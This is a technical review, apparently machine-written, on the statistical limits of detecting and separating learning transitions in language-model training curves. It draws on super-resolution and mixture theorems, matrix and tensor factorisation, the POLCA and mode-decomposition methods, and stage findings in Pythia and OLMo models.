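A filter can make the ripple easier to see in a plot, but not easier to detect. At a spacing of two widths, the blurring reduces the original wave to about a thousandth of its amplitude. To undo the blurring, deconvolution has to amplify the ripple about 980 times, and it amplifies the noise at the same frequency by the same factor.

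Scarlett notes in *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning* that the data processing inequality holds for total variation, so nothing an analyst does to the data can increase the distance V between the two cases. This includes applying smoothing, differentiation, wavelets or any neural network that takes only the curve as input.

More checkpoints help, but the closest resolvable spacing shrinks only with the logarithm of their number. With 154 checkpoints and the noise level in the table, the 5 percent error rate corresponds to a spacing of about 3.8 widths. A hundred times as many checkpoints would reduce it to 2.5 widths, and ten thousand times as many to 1.9. Halving the spacing from 3.8 widths takes about 7,700 times as many checkpoints, and halving it again takes about 240 million times as many as that. Reducing the noise tenfold has the same effect as using a hundred times as many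 checkpoints.

If transitions were 1,000 steps wide and spaced 3.8 widths apart, a Pythia run would have room for about 37 of them, compared with the upper limit of 51 from counting unknowns. Even 37 is optimistic, because the calculation assumes the analyst has only two candidates to choose between.

### Theorems about nearby spikes

Researchers in imaging have proved related limits for point sources of light. In their model, an unknown row of spikes passes through an instrument that transmits only frequencies up to a cutoff f_c. Recovering finer detail than the instrument transmits is called super-resolution. The rate of change in a training run has a similar form, a row of spikes at the centres of the transitions, each blurred by a logistic pulse. The pulse weakens high frequencies gradually instead of cutting them off.

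Candès and Fernandez-Granda (2012), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution*, proved that without noise a convex optimisation recovers every spike's position and size exactly if the spikes are at least 2/f_c apart, or 1.87/f_c if their sizes are real-valued, where f_c is the highest frequency the instrument transmits. The method doesn't require the number of spikes in advance. For noisy data and spikes on a fixed grid, they proved that the error is at most proportional to the noise times the square of the super-resolution factor (SRF), which is how many times finer the grid is than the detail the instrument transmits.

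They also explain why assuming there are few spikes isn't enough when the spikes can cluster. Using earlier work by Slepian, they show that at an SRF of 4, some patterns of 48 adjacent spikes keep less than 10⁻⁶⁷ of their strength after passing through the instrument. Even if we knew where the spikes were, we couldn't recover their sizes.

*Super-resolution, Extremal Functions and the Condition Number of Vandermonde Matrices* (Moitra, 2014) gives the exact threshold for separating spikes. For spikes on a circle of length 1 with a minimum separation d, a cutoff frequency above 1/d + 1 is enough to recover them, with an error that falls as a power of the noise. If the cutoff is below (1 − ε)/d, there are two sets of k spikes that no method can tell apart unless the noise is exponentially small in εk. This also holds for random normal noise.

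Moitra's two sets are the odd and even members of one evenly spaced row, much like the two offset trains above. The main wave that distinguishes them has frequency 1/d, so an instrument with a cutoff below 1/d removes it. *Super-Resolution of Point Sources via Convex Programming* (2015) illustrates this with two signals that share no spikes. Each has a minimum separation of 0.9/f_c, and their measurements are almost indistinguishable.

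A small cluster is a different problem, because the limit then depends on the number of spikes in it. Donoho first analysed this in 1992 for spikes on a grid. If any stretch of length d contains at most d spikes, the worst-case error grows as the noise times a power of the SRF between 2d − 1 and 2d + 1. Batenkov, Goldman and Yomdin (2019), in *Super-resolution of near-colliding point sources*, removed the grid and allowed only p of the spikes to cluster. In their theorem, the noise never exceeds ε at any frequency, and the SRF compares the resolution limit with the smallest distance in the cluster. The best possible worst-case errors are of order

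- ε · SRF^(2p−2) for positions, in units of the resolution limit
- ε · SRF^(2p−1) for sizes

The errors for isolated spikes don't grow with the SRF, so one crowded stretch needn't make the dates of transitions elsewhere less accurate. Within a cluster of p spikes, the finest resolvable distance is proportional to ε^(1/(2p−1)), where ε is the noise level. Halving that distance requires reducing the noise by a factor of 8 for two spikes, 32 for three and 512 for five. If averaging over more data reduces the noise, this takes about 64, 1,000 and 260,000 times as much data.

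The errors for two sigmoids in the previous section grew at rates similar to those in these formulas. When the separation ratio fell from 2 to 1, the error in each centre rose 3.4-fold and the error in each size rose 7.4-fold, compared with 4-fold and 8-fold under the formulas. The comparison is rough because the width was also unknown in the two-sigmoid case.

### Theorems about mixtures

In a mixture problem, the analyst has n event times drawn at random from the mixture instead of a noisy curve.

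Moitra and Valiant placed normal curves at evenly spaced points and gave them weights that themselves follow a normal curve. The sum is almost identical to a single, wider normal curve. They then added the same extra components to both distributions, so that no component has a negligible weight. With k² + 1 components, the total absolute difference between the two densities is at most

11k · e^(−k²/24)

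For 401 components this is about 0.000013, out of a maximum of 2. The amount of data needed to learn a mixture therefore grows exponentially with the number of components in the worst case. For any fixed number of components, however, they gave an algorithm whose data needs grow only polynomially with the required precision.

Polynomial growth can still be steep. In *Tight Bounds for Learning a Mixture of Two Gaussians*, Hardt and Price (2014) studied two normal components with unknown means and variances. Estimating the parameters to within a fraction ε of the overall standard deviation takes about ε⁻¹² observations in the worst case, so halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. If the means are clearly separated relative to the overall standard deviation, ε⁻² observations are enough, and halving the error takes only 4 times as much data. For k components, they proved a lower bound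 of ε^(−(6k−2)) observations.

Their proof also uses two points, which are mixtures with clearly different parameters but distributions so similar that no test could distinguish them with fewer observations.

Heinrich and Kahn (2015), in *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation*, covered a wider range of shapes. Suppose the true mixture is close to one with m₀ components, and the analyst allows for up to m. The best possible error then falls as

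n^(−1/(4(m − m₀) + 2))

For two components that have nearly merged into one, the error scales as the amount of data to the power −1/6, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. For three components, it takes 1,024 times as much. These factors match those for clusters of spikes, although the two theories start from different kinds of data.

### What carries over to logistic transitions

Heinrich and Kahn's theorem requires strong identifiability. According to *Optimal Bayesian estimation of Gaussian mixtures with growing number of components* (2020), a family of shifted copies of one density satisfies this condition if the density and enough of its derivatives vanish far from the centre. The logistic density qualifies because it and all its derivatives decay exponentially. The theorem's rates should therefore apply to logistic transitions with a shared, known width, once noisy checkpoints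 replace random event times.

Hardt and Price's twelfth power may not apply to logistic pulses. Moving two halves of a normal curve slightly apart has exactly the same leading effect as increasing the variance, which makes unknown variances especially troublesome. For a logistic pulse, the effects of splitting and widening are only nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.98, as found earlier.

Normal and logistic pulses differ even more in dense trains. The Fourier transform of a normal curve falls with frequency f as the exponential of −f², while that of a logistic pulse falls roughly as the exponential of −f. At a spacing of two logistic widths, normal pulses with the same standard deviation would leave a ripple of less than two parts in ten million, more than 10,000 times smaller than the logistic ripple. Applying the theorems for normal curves directly would therefore make dense transitions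 look much harder to separate than they are.

The sharp thresholds from imaging don't apply here either, because they depend on the instrument's cutoff frequency. Chen and Moitra proved that for blurred discs of light, the data required grows only polynomially with the number of sources if they are separated by more than about 1.53 times Abbe's limit. Below about 1.15 times the limit, it can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of sources. They found no such limit for any fixed number of sources. A logistic pulse has no cutoff frequency, so noise sets the effective cutoff, and better data moves it slightly.

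An analyst who doesn't assume a limited number of transitions must recover a whole learning-time spectrum from its blurred version. Statisticians call a blur supersmooth if its Fourier transform falls exponentially or faster, as the logistic's does. *Deconvolution with Unknown Error Distribution Interpreted as Blind Isotonic Regression* (2018) restates a 1991 theorem by Fan that, for such blurs, the error of a standard estimator falls only as a power of ln n, where n is the sample size.

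*Minimax rates of convergence for Wasserstein deconvolution with supersmooth errors* (2013) proves that other estimators can't avoid this slow improvement. It measures error by how far one has to move the estimated distribution to turn it into the true one. For a logistic blur, the average distance falls no faster than 1/ln n in the worst case, where n is the number of event times. Halving the error therefore requires roughly squaring n, for example from a million to a trillion.

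### A theorem about training curves

None of these theorems is about neural networks. The closest result is for a quadratic network learning to imitate a teacher. *Spectral Indistinguishability and Learning-Curve Identifiability in Quadratic Networks* (2026) proves that the exact loss curve over any time interval, however short, determines the teacher's eigenvalues and the network's initial state, up to a rotation of both.

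The proof relies on the exponents in the noise-free curve. Some are sums of others, and the ones that aren't reveal the individual eigenvalues. The theorem assumes that no eigenvalue is a combination of the others with rational coefficients, and that the analyst knows the unit of time and the scale of the loss. It also excludes certain special initial states.

This establishes exact identifiability from a single averaged curve. But according to the paper, recovering all the exponents exactly is an unstable way to estimate them, because fitting sums of exponentials is sensitive to noise. A limited search found no theorem giving the minimum spacing of resolvable transitions in a noisy training trajectory. The ripple calculation applies to training only if the sum of logistic transitions describes the curve well.

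### Assumptions that change the limit

A two-point argument fails for a pair of transition sets, A and B, if the analyst can rule out either one in advance. For instance, an analyst who knows that the transitions are exactly equal and evenly spaced can rule out the blended sets used above, and can therefore work out all the centres from the start of the sequence.

A known shape is enough for exact recovery from perfect data. Schiebinger, Robeva and Recht (2015), in *Superresolution without Separation*, proved that for suitable shapes, 2M + 1 noise-free measurements determine M shifted copies, however close together they are. With noise, the smoothness of the shape matters a great deal. Suppose each transition were a straight ramp with the same 10-to-90-percent rise as a sigmoid. At a spacing of two widths, a train of ramps would leave a ripple of about 17 percent, compared with 0.2 percent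 for sigmoids, because the corners of a ramp contain high frequencies that a sigmoid lacks. (Ramps have a weakness of their own, since the ripple disappears completely when the length of the ramp is a whole number of spacings.)

Narrower transitions make an even larger difference. If the widths halve while the centres stay fixed, a spacing of two widths becomes four. The ripple rises from 0.2 to 14 percent, and the number of checkpoints needed falls from about 510,000 to 106. The limit for late transitions in language models therefore depends heavily on whether they widen with learning time. A few narrow transitions could stand out even where the many wide ones around them merge.

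When transitions are sparse, meaning few in number, the required data grows as a power law instead of exponentially. This helps a lot with two or three transitions but less with ten, where halving the distances within a cluster would take about 270 billion (2³⁸) times as much data.

Requiring every transition to lower the loss rules out some extreme alternatives. Otherwise, one could add a long series of transitions, spaced one width apart and each ten times the size of a real one, that alternately raise and lower the loss. In the middle of the series, they would change the curve by less than 1 percent of a real transition's size. *Sparse non-negative super-resolution* (2018) shows that, for suitable shapes, requiring positive sizes is enough to ensure that every solution that fits slightly noisy data is close to the true one. *Super-Resolution of Positive Sources* (Morgenshtern and Candès,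 2015) proves that linear programming can recover positive spikes stably, with an accuracy that depends on how crowded they are.

Assuming that all transitions have positive sizes doesn't remove the basic limit, though, because both offset trains consist entirely of positive transitions. For clusters of p spikes, *Super-resolution of positive near-colliding point sources* (2022) finds the same worst-case powers of the SRF as for spikes of either sign. The assumption may also be wrong for a language model, since its predictions of some tokens get worse during training.

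All of these limits apply to a single summed curve. If neighbouring transitions change different outputs, an analyst can measure those outputs separately instead of looking for the ripple in their sum.

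## Can more measurements separate transitions that happen at the same time?

Measuring outputs separately gives each transition its own curve only if the analyst knows which outputs each transition changes. The analyst rarely knows this in advance and has to work it out from the same measurements.

### What extra outputs add

Suppose the analyst records p outputs at each of n checkpoints and subtracts their starting values. With K transitions, the record is a matrix with n rows and p columns:

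Y = F Aᵀ + noise

Column k of F is the time course of transition k, g((t − cₖ)/sₖ). The matching column of A is that transition's direction aₖ, which gives the change in every output.

The two transitions in the earlier example were one width apart, with ten checkpoints per width, and their summed curve differed from the best single sigmoid by only 1.8σ² in squared error. If they instead change the outputs in perpendicular directions, each by 50 times the noise, the outputs follow a bent path. A single transition would move the outputs along a straight line, and the best straight line differs from the bent path by about 2,050σ² in squared error. With a hundred outputs, fitting a second direction to noise alone would reduce the squared error by only a few hundred σ², so the analyst can easily reject a single transition.

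Estimates of when the two transitions happen improve much less. The table gives approximate standard errors for each transition's centre, in units of the transition width, assuming both transitions are logistic and share the same unknown width.

| What the analyst measures | Separation ratio 2 | Separation ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One summed curve | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| All outputs, with unknown directions | 0.07 | 0.20 |
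| An output that only one transition changes | 0.015 | 0.015 |

If the directions of the two transitions are unknown, an analyst can get almost the same path by moving the centres further apart and making the directions more alike. The large gain comes from finding an output, or a combination of outputs, that responds to only one of the transitions.

### The mixing problem

Finding such a combination is hard because many pairs of F and A fit equally well. For any invertible K × K matrix M,

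F Aᵀ = (F M)(M⁻¹ Aᵀ)

so the mixed time courses F M, with correspondingly mixed directions, give exactly the same record. More checkpoints or less noise can't help. According to *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2016), a matrix factorisation is never essentially unique unless it has only one component or the analyst adds constraints.

*Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (Janzamin, Ge and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a table of students' test scores. Two abilities, verbal and quantitative, explain the whole table, but so do other pairs of abilities that rank the students differently. We can therefore work out from the table how many abilities there are, but not which student has the most quantitative ability.

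PCA gives a single answer only because it requires the components to be perpendicular. It finds the K-dimensional space that contains the transitions, but its components don't match the individual transitions, because the transitions' time courses all rise during the same run and so aren't perpendicular. If two equal transitions with perpendicular directions lie symmetrically around the middle of a run, PC1 is their sum and PC2 is their difference. The PC2 score rises during one transition and falls back during the other, so it looks like a temporary change halfway between them, although no such change happened.

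### Constraints on time courses and directions

Requiring each time course to be a sigmoid removes the ambiguity in noise-free data if the directions are linearly independent. No weighted sum of different sigmoids is a single sigmoid, so the true time courses are the only mixtures that are sigmoids. As the table above shows, noise weakens this constraint considerably when the transitions overlap.

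Transitions much shorter than the gap between checkpoints have an even simpler shape, 0 before and 1 after. *Identifiability for Blind Source Separation of Multiple Finite Alphabet Linear Mixtures* (Behr and Munk, 2015) works out when an analyst can recover signals with a known set of values from a single weighted sum. For two signals that are 0 or 1, with positive weights adding up to 1, the weights must differ, and at some point one signal must be 1 while the other is 0. If both always switch together, the sum takes only the values 0 and 1, and any such weights fit. *Multiscale Blind Source Separation* (2016) extends this recovery to noisy data with unknown change points.

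Behr and Munk also show that if the signals switch on and off at random, the probability that they are identifiable approaches 1 exponentially fast as the series gets longer. But most transitions in training happen only once, so a longer run adds checkpoints after both transitions without adding new on-off combinations.

Another option is to require every time course and direction to be non-negative, as when each transition only lowers token losses. For permanent transitions this isn't enough. If g₁ comes before g₂ and they have the same width, then

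g₁ a₁ + g₂ a₂ = (g₁ − g₂) a₁ + g₂ (a₁ + a₂)

Everything on the right side is also non-negative. The right side describes a temporary change followed by a permanent one, whereas the left side describes two permanent changes.

Applying the constraint to the rates of change works better. The analyst can then subtract at most a fraction e^(−r) of one pulse from the other before the result becomes negative, where r is the separation ratio. That fraction is 37 percent when r is 1 and 2 percent when r is 4. However, taking differences between checkpoints amplifies the noise.

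*On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes a general condition for uniqueness, which requires both factors to be "sufficiently scattered". This condition is weaker than requiring each component to appear alone somewhere, but *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that both factors are unlikely to meet it in practice. Researchers therefore often add a preference for sparse factors.

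Assuming sparsity is reasonable for training data if each transition affects only some of the tokens. If one transition affects 200 tokens and another affects a different 200, a direction that mixes them has non-zero entries for all 400, so the analyst can look for the combination with the fewest non-zero entries. This becomes unreliable when the two sets of tokens mostly overlap.

Independent component analysis looks for statistically independent components. The time courses of permanent transitions aren't independent. For example, two abrupt steps at 40 and 60 percent of a run have a correlation of 0.67. The analyst would instead have to assume that the sizes of the changes are independent across outputs, so that knowing how much one transition changes a token doesn't help predict how much another does. The sizes must also not be normally distributed, because independent normal variables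 of equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so the method couldn't identify the original components.

### Comparing runs

Several training runs add a third axis to the record. Suppose the same transitions happen in two runs, with the same time courses and directions but different sizes. The noise-free records are

Y₁ = F D₁ Aᵀ and Y₂ = F D₂ Aᵀ

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of sizes. After reducing the data to K dimensions, so that the matrices can be inverted,

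Y₁ Y₂⁻¹ = F (D₁ D₂⁻¹) F⁻¹

The time courses are the eigenvectors of this product, and each eigenvalue is the ratio of a transition's sizes in the two runs. If no two ratios are equal, the solution is unique apart from order and scale. This doesn't require assuming a particular shape, sparsity or positive sizes.

A theorem by Kruskal covers more general cases. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. A three-way record has a unique decomposition into K components if

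k_F + k_A + k_D ≥ 2K + 2

where the columns of the third matrix list the sizes of each transition across runs. For five transitions with linearly independent time courses and directions, the first two ranks are 5, so the third must be at least 2. Two runs can achieve this. *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) replaces the Kruskal ranks with ordinary ranks in a broader result.

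Repeating a run with another random seed is a poor way to meet the condition. The sizes should hardly change when the data stay the same, so the ratios are all close to 1 and a little noise can mix the components. Changing the mixture of training data alters the model more, but it probably also alters the timing, which the equations above assume is fixed. Fitting can also fail, and *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* describes fits in which two components grow without limit and nearly cancel.

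Differences in timing between runs are useful if the analyst stacks the runs so that each transition has one long time course covering all of them. Suppose two transitions both happen at step 10,000 in one run, so the analyst can observe only their combined change, a₁ + a₂. In a second run, they happen at steps 8,000 and 12,000 respectively, and each takes a few hundred steps. At step 10,000 of that run, the outputs have changed by a₁ alone. Subtracting a₁ from the total change gives a₂. The analyst can then split the combined change in the first run between the two transitions, provided the directions are the same in both runs.

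If two transitions have identical time courses in every observed run, observation can't show whether they are separate or a single transition that affects two kinds of output. To find out, researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing the training data for one ability and checking whether the other still appears.

### Splitting the test data

A simpler approach, disaggregation, is to divide the test tokens into groups and examine each group's average loss. With G equal groups and independent noise, each group's average covers 1/G as many tokens, so its noise is √G times larger than in the overall average. If a transition affects only the tokens in one group, its size in that group's average is G times larger, because no unaffected tokens dilute it.

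In the previous section, locating a long train of equal transitions took about 510,000 checkpoints when neighbouring transitions were two widths apart and the noise was a tenth of one transition's size. If the analyst splits the tokens into two groups so that neighbouring transitions always fall in different groups, about 53 checkpoints are enough. The spacing within each group is then four widths and the transitions double in size, while the noise rises by a factor of only 1.4.

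Splitting the tokens at random would make the transitions harder to separate. Both groups would contain every transition at its original size and spacing, but with more noise, and each would need about a million checkpoints. Once a group contains only tokens that the same transition affects, dividing it further also adds noise without reducing overlap. Wang and colleagues found the curves for individual tokens so noisy that they fitted only the main drop in each.

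Analysts often group tokens with similar loss curves, then date transitions from the same curves. Curves that happen to have a noisy dip at the same checkpoint will end up in the same group and produce a false drop in the group's average. Choosing the groups in one run and dating the transitions in another avoids this.

### Tokens that depend on several skills

Splitting the loss by token doesn't help if one token depends on several skills. In 457 + 268 = 725, the tens digit of the answer requires adding 5 and 6 and also carrying 1 from the units. A model that can't carry would predict 1 instead of 2. The loss on that digit can fall when the model learns to add the column and again when it learns to carry, so a single token's loss curve can contain overlapping transitions.

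Michaud and colleagues borrowed terms from genetics, calling a token "monogenic" if it depends on one skill, as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene, and "polygenic" if it depends on several. They describe a spectrum between the two and suspect that most tokens in natural language are polygenic. Language also seems more complicated than their toy task because the losses on individual tokens don't form separate clusters for learned and unlearned tokens. Their evidence comes mainly from comparing models of different sizes, so it bears only indirectly on when a model learns each skill during training.

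The monogenic assumption is still common because it makes the mathematics simple. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses it to derive a scaling law. The simplification may do little harm to forecasts of average loss, but an analyst who wants to find when each skill was learned also has to divide each token's loss among skills.

### How POLCA divides a token's loss

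Kangaslahti and colleagues developed Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA) to separate transitions that happen at the same time. It divides the change in each token's loss among directions in weight space, because learning to add columns and learning to carry may move the weights in different directions even when both affect the same token.

The researchers first choose directions using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its top eigenvector is the direction in which the loss surface curves most steeply. At regular intervals during training, they calculate the top eigenvector at right angles to all the directions already chosen and add it to the list. Training often moves back and forth along the most steeply curved directions instead of making lasting progress, so they later discard any direction along which the average loss rose overall.

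Next, they allocate the loss. Between two checkpoints, the weights move by Δθ. For a token x and a direction b of length 1, the allocated change in loss is approximately

(b · ∇L(x)) (b · Δθ) + ½ λ (b · Δθ)²

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the token's loss and λ is the curvature of that loss along b. For example, if the token's loss falls by 5 per unit of movement along b, and the weights move 0.01 units that way, the first term allocates a fall of 0.05 to b. Adding up the allocations over time gives one "projected loss" curve for every token and direction.

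These curves use information missing from the recorded outputs. A gradient shows how a token's loss would change if the weights moved in only one direction, which never happens during the run. But the mixing problem also applies to the choice of directions. Rotating perpendicular directions within the space they span changes how much of the loss change is allocated to each one, but not the first-order total. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that a Hessian eigenvector could combine several concepts, and that directions that aren't perpendicular might represent concepts more cleanly.

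For each direction, they discard tokens whose projected loss rose and group the others with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and labels the remaining points as outliers. They then date each token's curve f by finding the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

A cluster has a "hidden breakthrough" if the average of these dates falls after the overall loss has flattened. Taken literally, the formula gives the date when a drop ends, because a falling curve bends upwards most sharply where it levels off. For a sigmoid, that is about 1.3 widths after the centre. The paper, however, describes the date as the start of the breakthrough.

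### Carrying digits and continuing sentences

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on their small three-digit addition model, using 1,250 problems with four output digits each. They chose 50 directions, one every 200 steps of a 10,000-step run. The average loss flattened around step 1,000.

Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by position, because the model learned each position at a different time, but it didn't separate digits that need a carry from those that don't. In the purest cluster, 51 percent of the tokens involved a carry. If all digits are equally likely, about 45 percent of tens digits and 49.5 percent of hundreds digits need one, so 51 percent is hardly better than no separation. With POLCA, 97 percent of the tokens in the purest cluster involved a carry, and that cluster contained 74 percent of the relevant carries, not counting outliers.

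The table compares several versions of the analysis. Loss change allocation is an older method that uses individual weights as its directions. The squared gradient measures how strongly a token's loss responds to movement along a direction, whether or not the weights move that way.

| Curves clustered | Carries in the purest cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51% | 0% |
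| Change in loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss change allocation, 50 weights | 79% | 2% |
| Squared gradient, POLCA's directions | 66% | 28% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 95% | 31% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |
| POLCA, checkpoints in random order when choosing directions | 86% | 30% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 3% |

For English, they trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia for 14,000 steps and followed 12,600 tokens. Of 30 directions, they kept 26 along which the average loss fell. In 22 of these, at least one cluster had a simple grammatical description, meaning one or two parts of speech made up at least 70 percent of its tokens at a given position. One cluster consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the projected loss moved one way for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and the opposite way for similar phrases,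 such as items in a list. Some of these curves changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

The English results are harder to assess because the correct grouping is unknown. The researchers refined the automatic labels by hand after looking at the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster. They don't report how often randomly chosen groups of tokens would receive a simple label. The experiment is good evidence that POLCA groups related grammatical contexts, but weaker evidence that the model learned each of them in a separate transition.

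### How much depends on POLCA's settings?

POLCA still found a cluster that was 90 percent carries when it used fifty random directions, which contain almost none of the weights' movement in a space of 9.5 million dimensions. Problems with a carry evidently have gradients in common that show up along many directions. This is strong evidence that carrying is a distinct skill in the model, but it doesn't show that the skill belongs to one particular direction.

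The hidden breakthroughs depend much more on the directions, and fall from 36 percent of clusters to 3 percent when the directions are random. Squared gradients also produced a rate of 28 percent along POLCA's directions, even though a squared gradient isn't a loss and a sudden change in it needn't mean the model improved. Kangaslahti and colleagues attribute the high rates mostly to how they construct the basis. They tried several other constructions and chose the Hessian eigenvectors because these worked best on the arithmetic task.

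The curvature term matters little. Leaving it out lowered the purity of the best carry cluster by less than three points and slightly improved a score that combines purity with coverage. This is reassuring because calculating the term requires the doubtful assumption that each token's loss curves most along the same directions as the average loss. In a small test, the estimated term had a typical error of 0.145, but that number is hard to interpret without the typical size of the true term. Another table gives a cosine similarity of 0.0005 and a distance of 0.9999 between curves with and without the term. These values would make sense if they had been swapped, since similar curves should have a cosine similarity close to 1.

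More importantly, the paper doesn't report how much of each token's total change in loss the 50 directions account for. If they miss a large share, a sudden drop in one projected curve could coincide with a rise along directions outside those 50.

The clustering settings are also a weakness. The researchers chose the settings that performed best on the arithmetic task, where they knew the answers, and used similar relative values for English. They don't report how the results change with the minimum cluster size, which was 150 tokens for arithmetic and 300 for English.

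The controls compared different directions and curves, but none ran the whole analysis on a model without breakthroughs. If noise spread the sharpest bends in such a model's curves evenly over the 10,000 steps, the average date for a cluster would be near step 5,000, and nearly every cluster would count as having a hidden breakthrough. The low rates of hidden breakthroughs for ordinary losses and random directions show that this doesn't happen automatically, since those curves bend most sharply early in training. A better control would be to train a model known to improve gradually, apply the same settings, and count the hidden breakthroughs.

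POLCA also needs many checkpoints, and calculating the Hessian eigenvectors takes a lot of compute. The researchers point out that larger models may require fewer checkpoints and a basis that takes less compute to calculate, which would leave less information for clustering.

### Decomposing the path of the weights

The path of the weights is a simpler source of directions. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) applies a singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA, to the changes in weights between neighbouring checkpoints. Each resulting "mode" is a fixed pattern of movement across all the weights, with an amplitude that varies over training. The gradient of the outputs then shows how movement along each mode changes the model's predictions.

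Honarvar applied this to 51 checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which give 50 modes, and ranked them by how much they affected the model's outputs on one set of texts. On 128 new contexts, the top 20 modes reproduced the change in the model's raw scores from the start to the end of training with an R² of 0.967. Shuffling the weights' coordinates and flipping some of their signs lowered the R² of all 50 modes to −0.89, so the result depends on which weights move together.

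But the 20-mode reconstruction's most likely token didn't match the trained model's in any of the 128 contexts. R² covers the scores of all 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary, while the top prediction depends only on the highest score. When Honarvar used 101 checkpoints and kept 80 of the 100 modes, the top predictions agreed in 64 percent of contexts. With complete updates and the same numerical precision, they agreed in 97 percent. An ability can therefore depend on modes that contribute little to the overall change in outputs, so an analyst who keeps only the leading modes could miss the transition that produced it.

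Ranking the modes by their movement in the weights gives a similar order to ranking them by their effect on outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but the differences matter when the analyst keeps only a few modes. The five modes with the largest effect on outputs gave an R² of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the five with the most movement. With 20 modes, the two rankings gave 0.97 and 0.94. Movement was spread across the equivalent of about 17 equally active modes. This isn't strong evidence of structure, because independent random steps that shrank with Pythia's learning rate would give about 22.

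A controlled experiment shows that some modes affect learning. Honarvar trained small transformers to find an earlier occurrence of a token and repeat what followed it, then retrained them from the same starting weights while blocking movement along the leading mode. This reduced accuracy on new sequences at step 7,000 from 96 to 30 percent. Blocking a mode with similar movement but less effect on outputs reduced it only to 89 percent. Blocking the top five modes together left accuracy at 39 percent, but this doesn't show how much each one contributes, because blocking any rotation of the five would prevent exactly the same movement.

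Individual modes also depend on the choice of checkpoints. In a related experiment, the space spanned by the five leading modes was computed from checkpoints saved every 100 steps and again from checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps. The two spaces had an overlap of only 0.53, where 1 means identical. Honarvar uses the modes to account for changes in outputs, not to date transitions. Each run has its own set of modes, and no one has yet tested whether the same modes recur in other runs or become active in the same order.

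## Have separate stages been found in large language models?

Several teams have looked for stages in public language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They have found a few boundaries early in training that recur across seeds and model sizes. The later boundaries they report mostly concern one ability at a time. Most of the evidence comes from the Pythia models, which trained on about 2.1 million tokens per step, and from the Allen Institute's OLMo models.

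### Grammar and word statistics

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tracked subject–verb agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each. At each checkpoint, they measured how often the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, and how similar its internal activations were to those at other checkpoints. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from chance, about 50 percent, to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. A smaller bend at 1 billion tokens suggests the model learned agreement with irregular plurals before agreement in sentences with a distracting clause.

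The other two models changed at different points in training. OLMo-1B changed at about 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens. The accuracy of BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, jumped at 6 billion tokens and levelled off after 55 billion. Bayazit and colleagues picked these points from plots in order to choose checkpoints for closer study, so a formal test might place them differently.

They then used a crosscoder, which describes the activations at several checkpoints with one shared dictionary of features. Each feature responds to a particular kind of input, so an analyst can track its strength through training. In Pythia-1B, a feature for prepositions had almost no effect on agreement at 1 and 4 billion tokens but affected it at 286 billion. So the way the model handled agreement had changed since 4 billion tokens, even though its accuracy had barely changed.

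Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They analysed 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint separately, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. At each checkpoint, they used a regression to predict the log-probability the model gave to a word. The predictors were the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability (how likely it is after the preceding four words), and its similarity in meaning to the context.

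Every model went through the same three phases. The weight on frequency first rose sharply, then fell as the weight on 5-gram probability rose, and finally both levelled off. Different seeds gave nearly identical curves. The timing varied more. Larger Pythia models generally changed earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models changed later.

This is strong evidence for a common order but weaker evidence for three separate stages. The models' predictions correlated most strongly with single-word frequencies at first, then with two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences. The middle phase therefore contains several overlapping peaks. The final phase covers most of training, including the period when larger models begin to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. By then the three quantities explain as little as half of the variance in the largest models'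 predictions, compared with 86 to 98 percent at the peak, so the regression could easily miss a later boundary.

### Changes inside the model

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. In both models, most of the features that emerged during training began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the loss had fallen close to the lowest value a model can reach using only the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. They call the period before step 1,000 a statistical learning phase and the rest of training a feature learning phase.

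The features formed at different times. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Most induction features, which help the model continue a repeated sequence, formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In the smaller model, some features appeared abruptly and others gradually. The boundary near step 1,000 therefore marks the start of a long period of staggered learning.

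The timing of the change near step 1,000 is also approximate. Pythia's checkpoints around that point are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so a change anywhere between steps 512 and 2,000 could seem to happen around step 1,000. The learning rate also peaks within this range, at step 1,430, after a gradual increase called warm-up.

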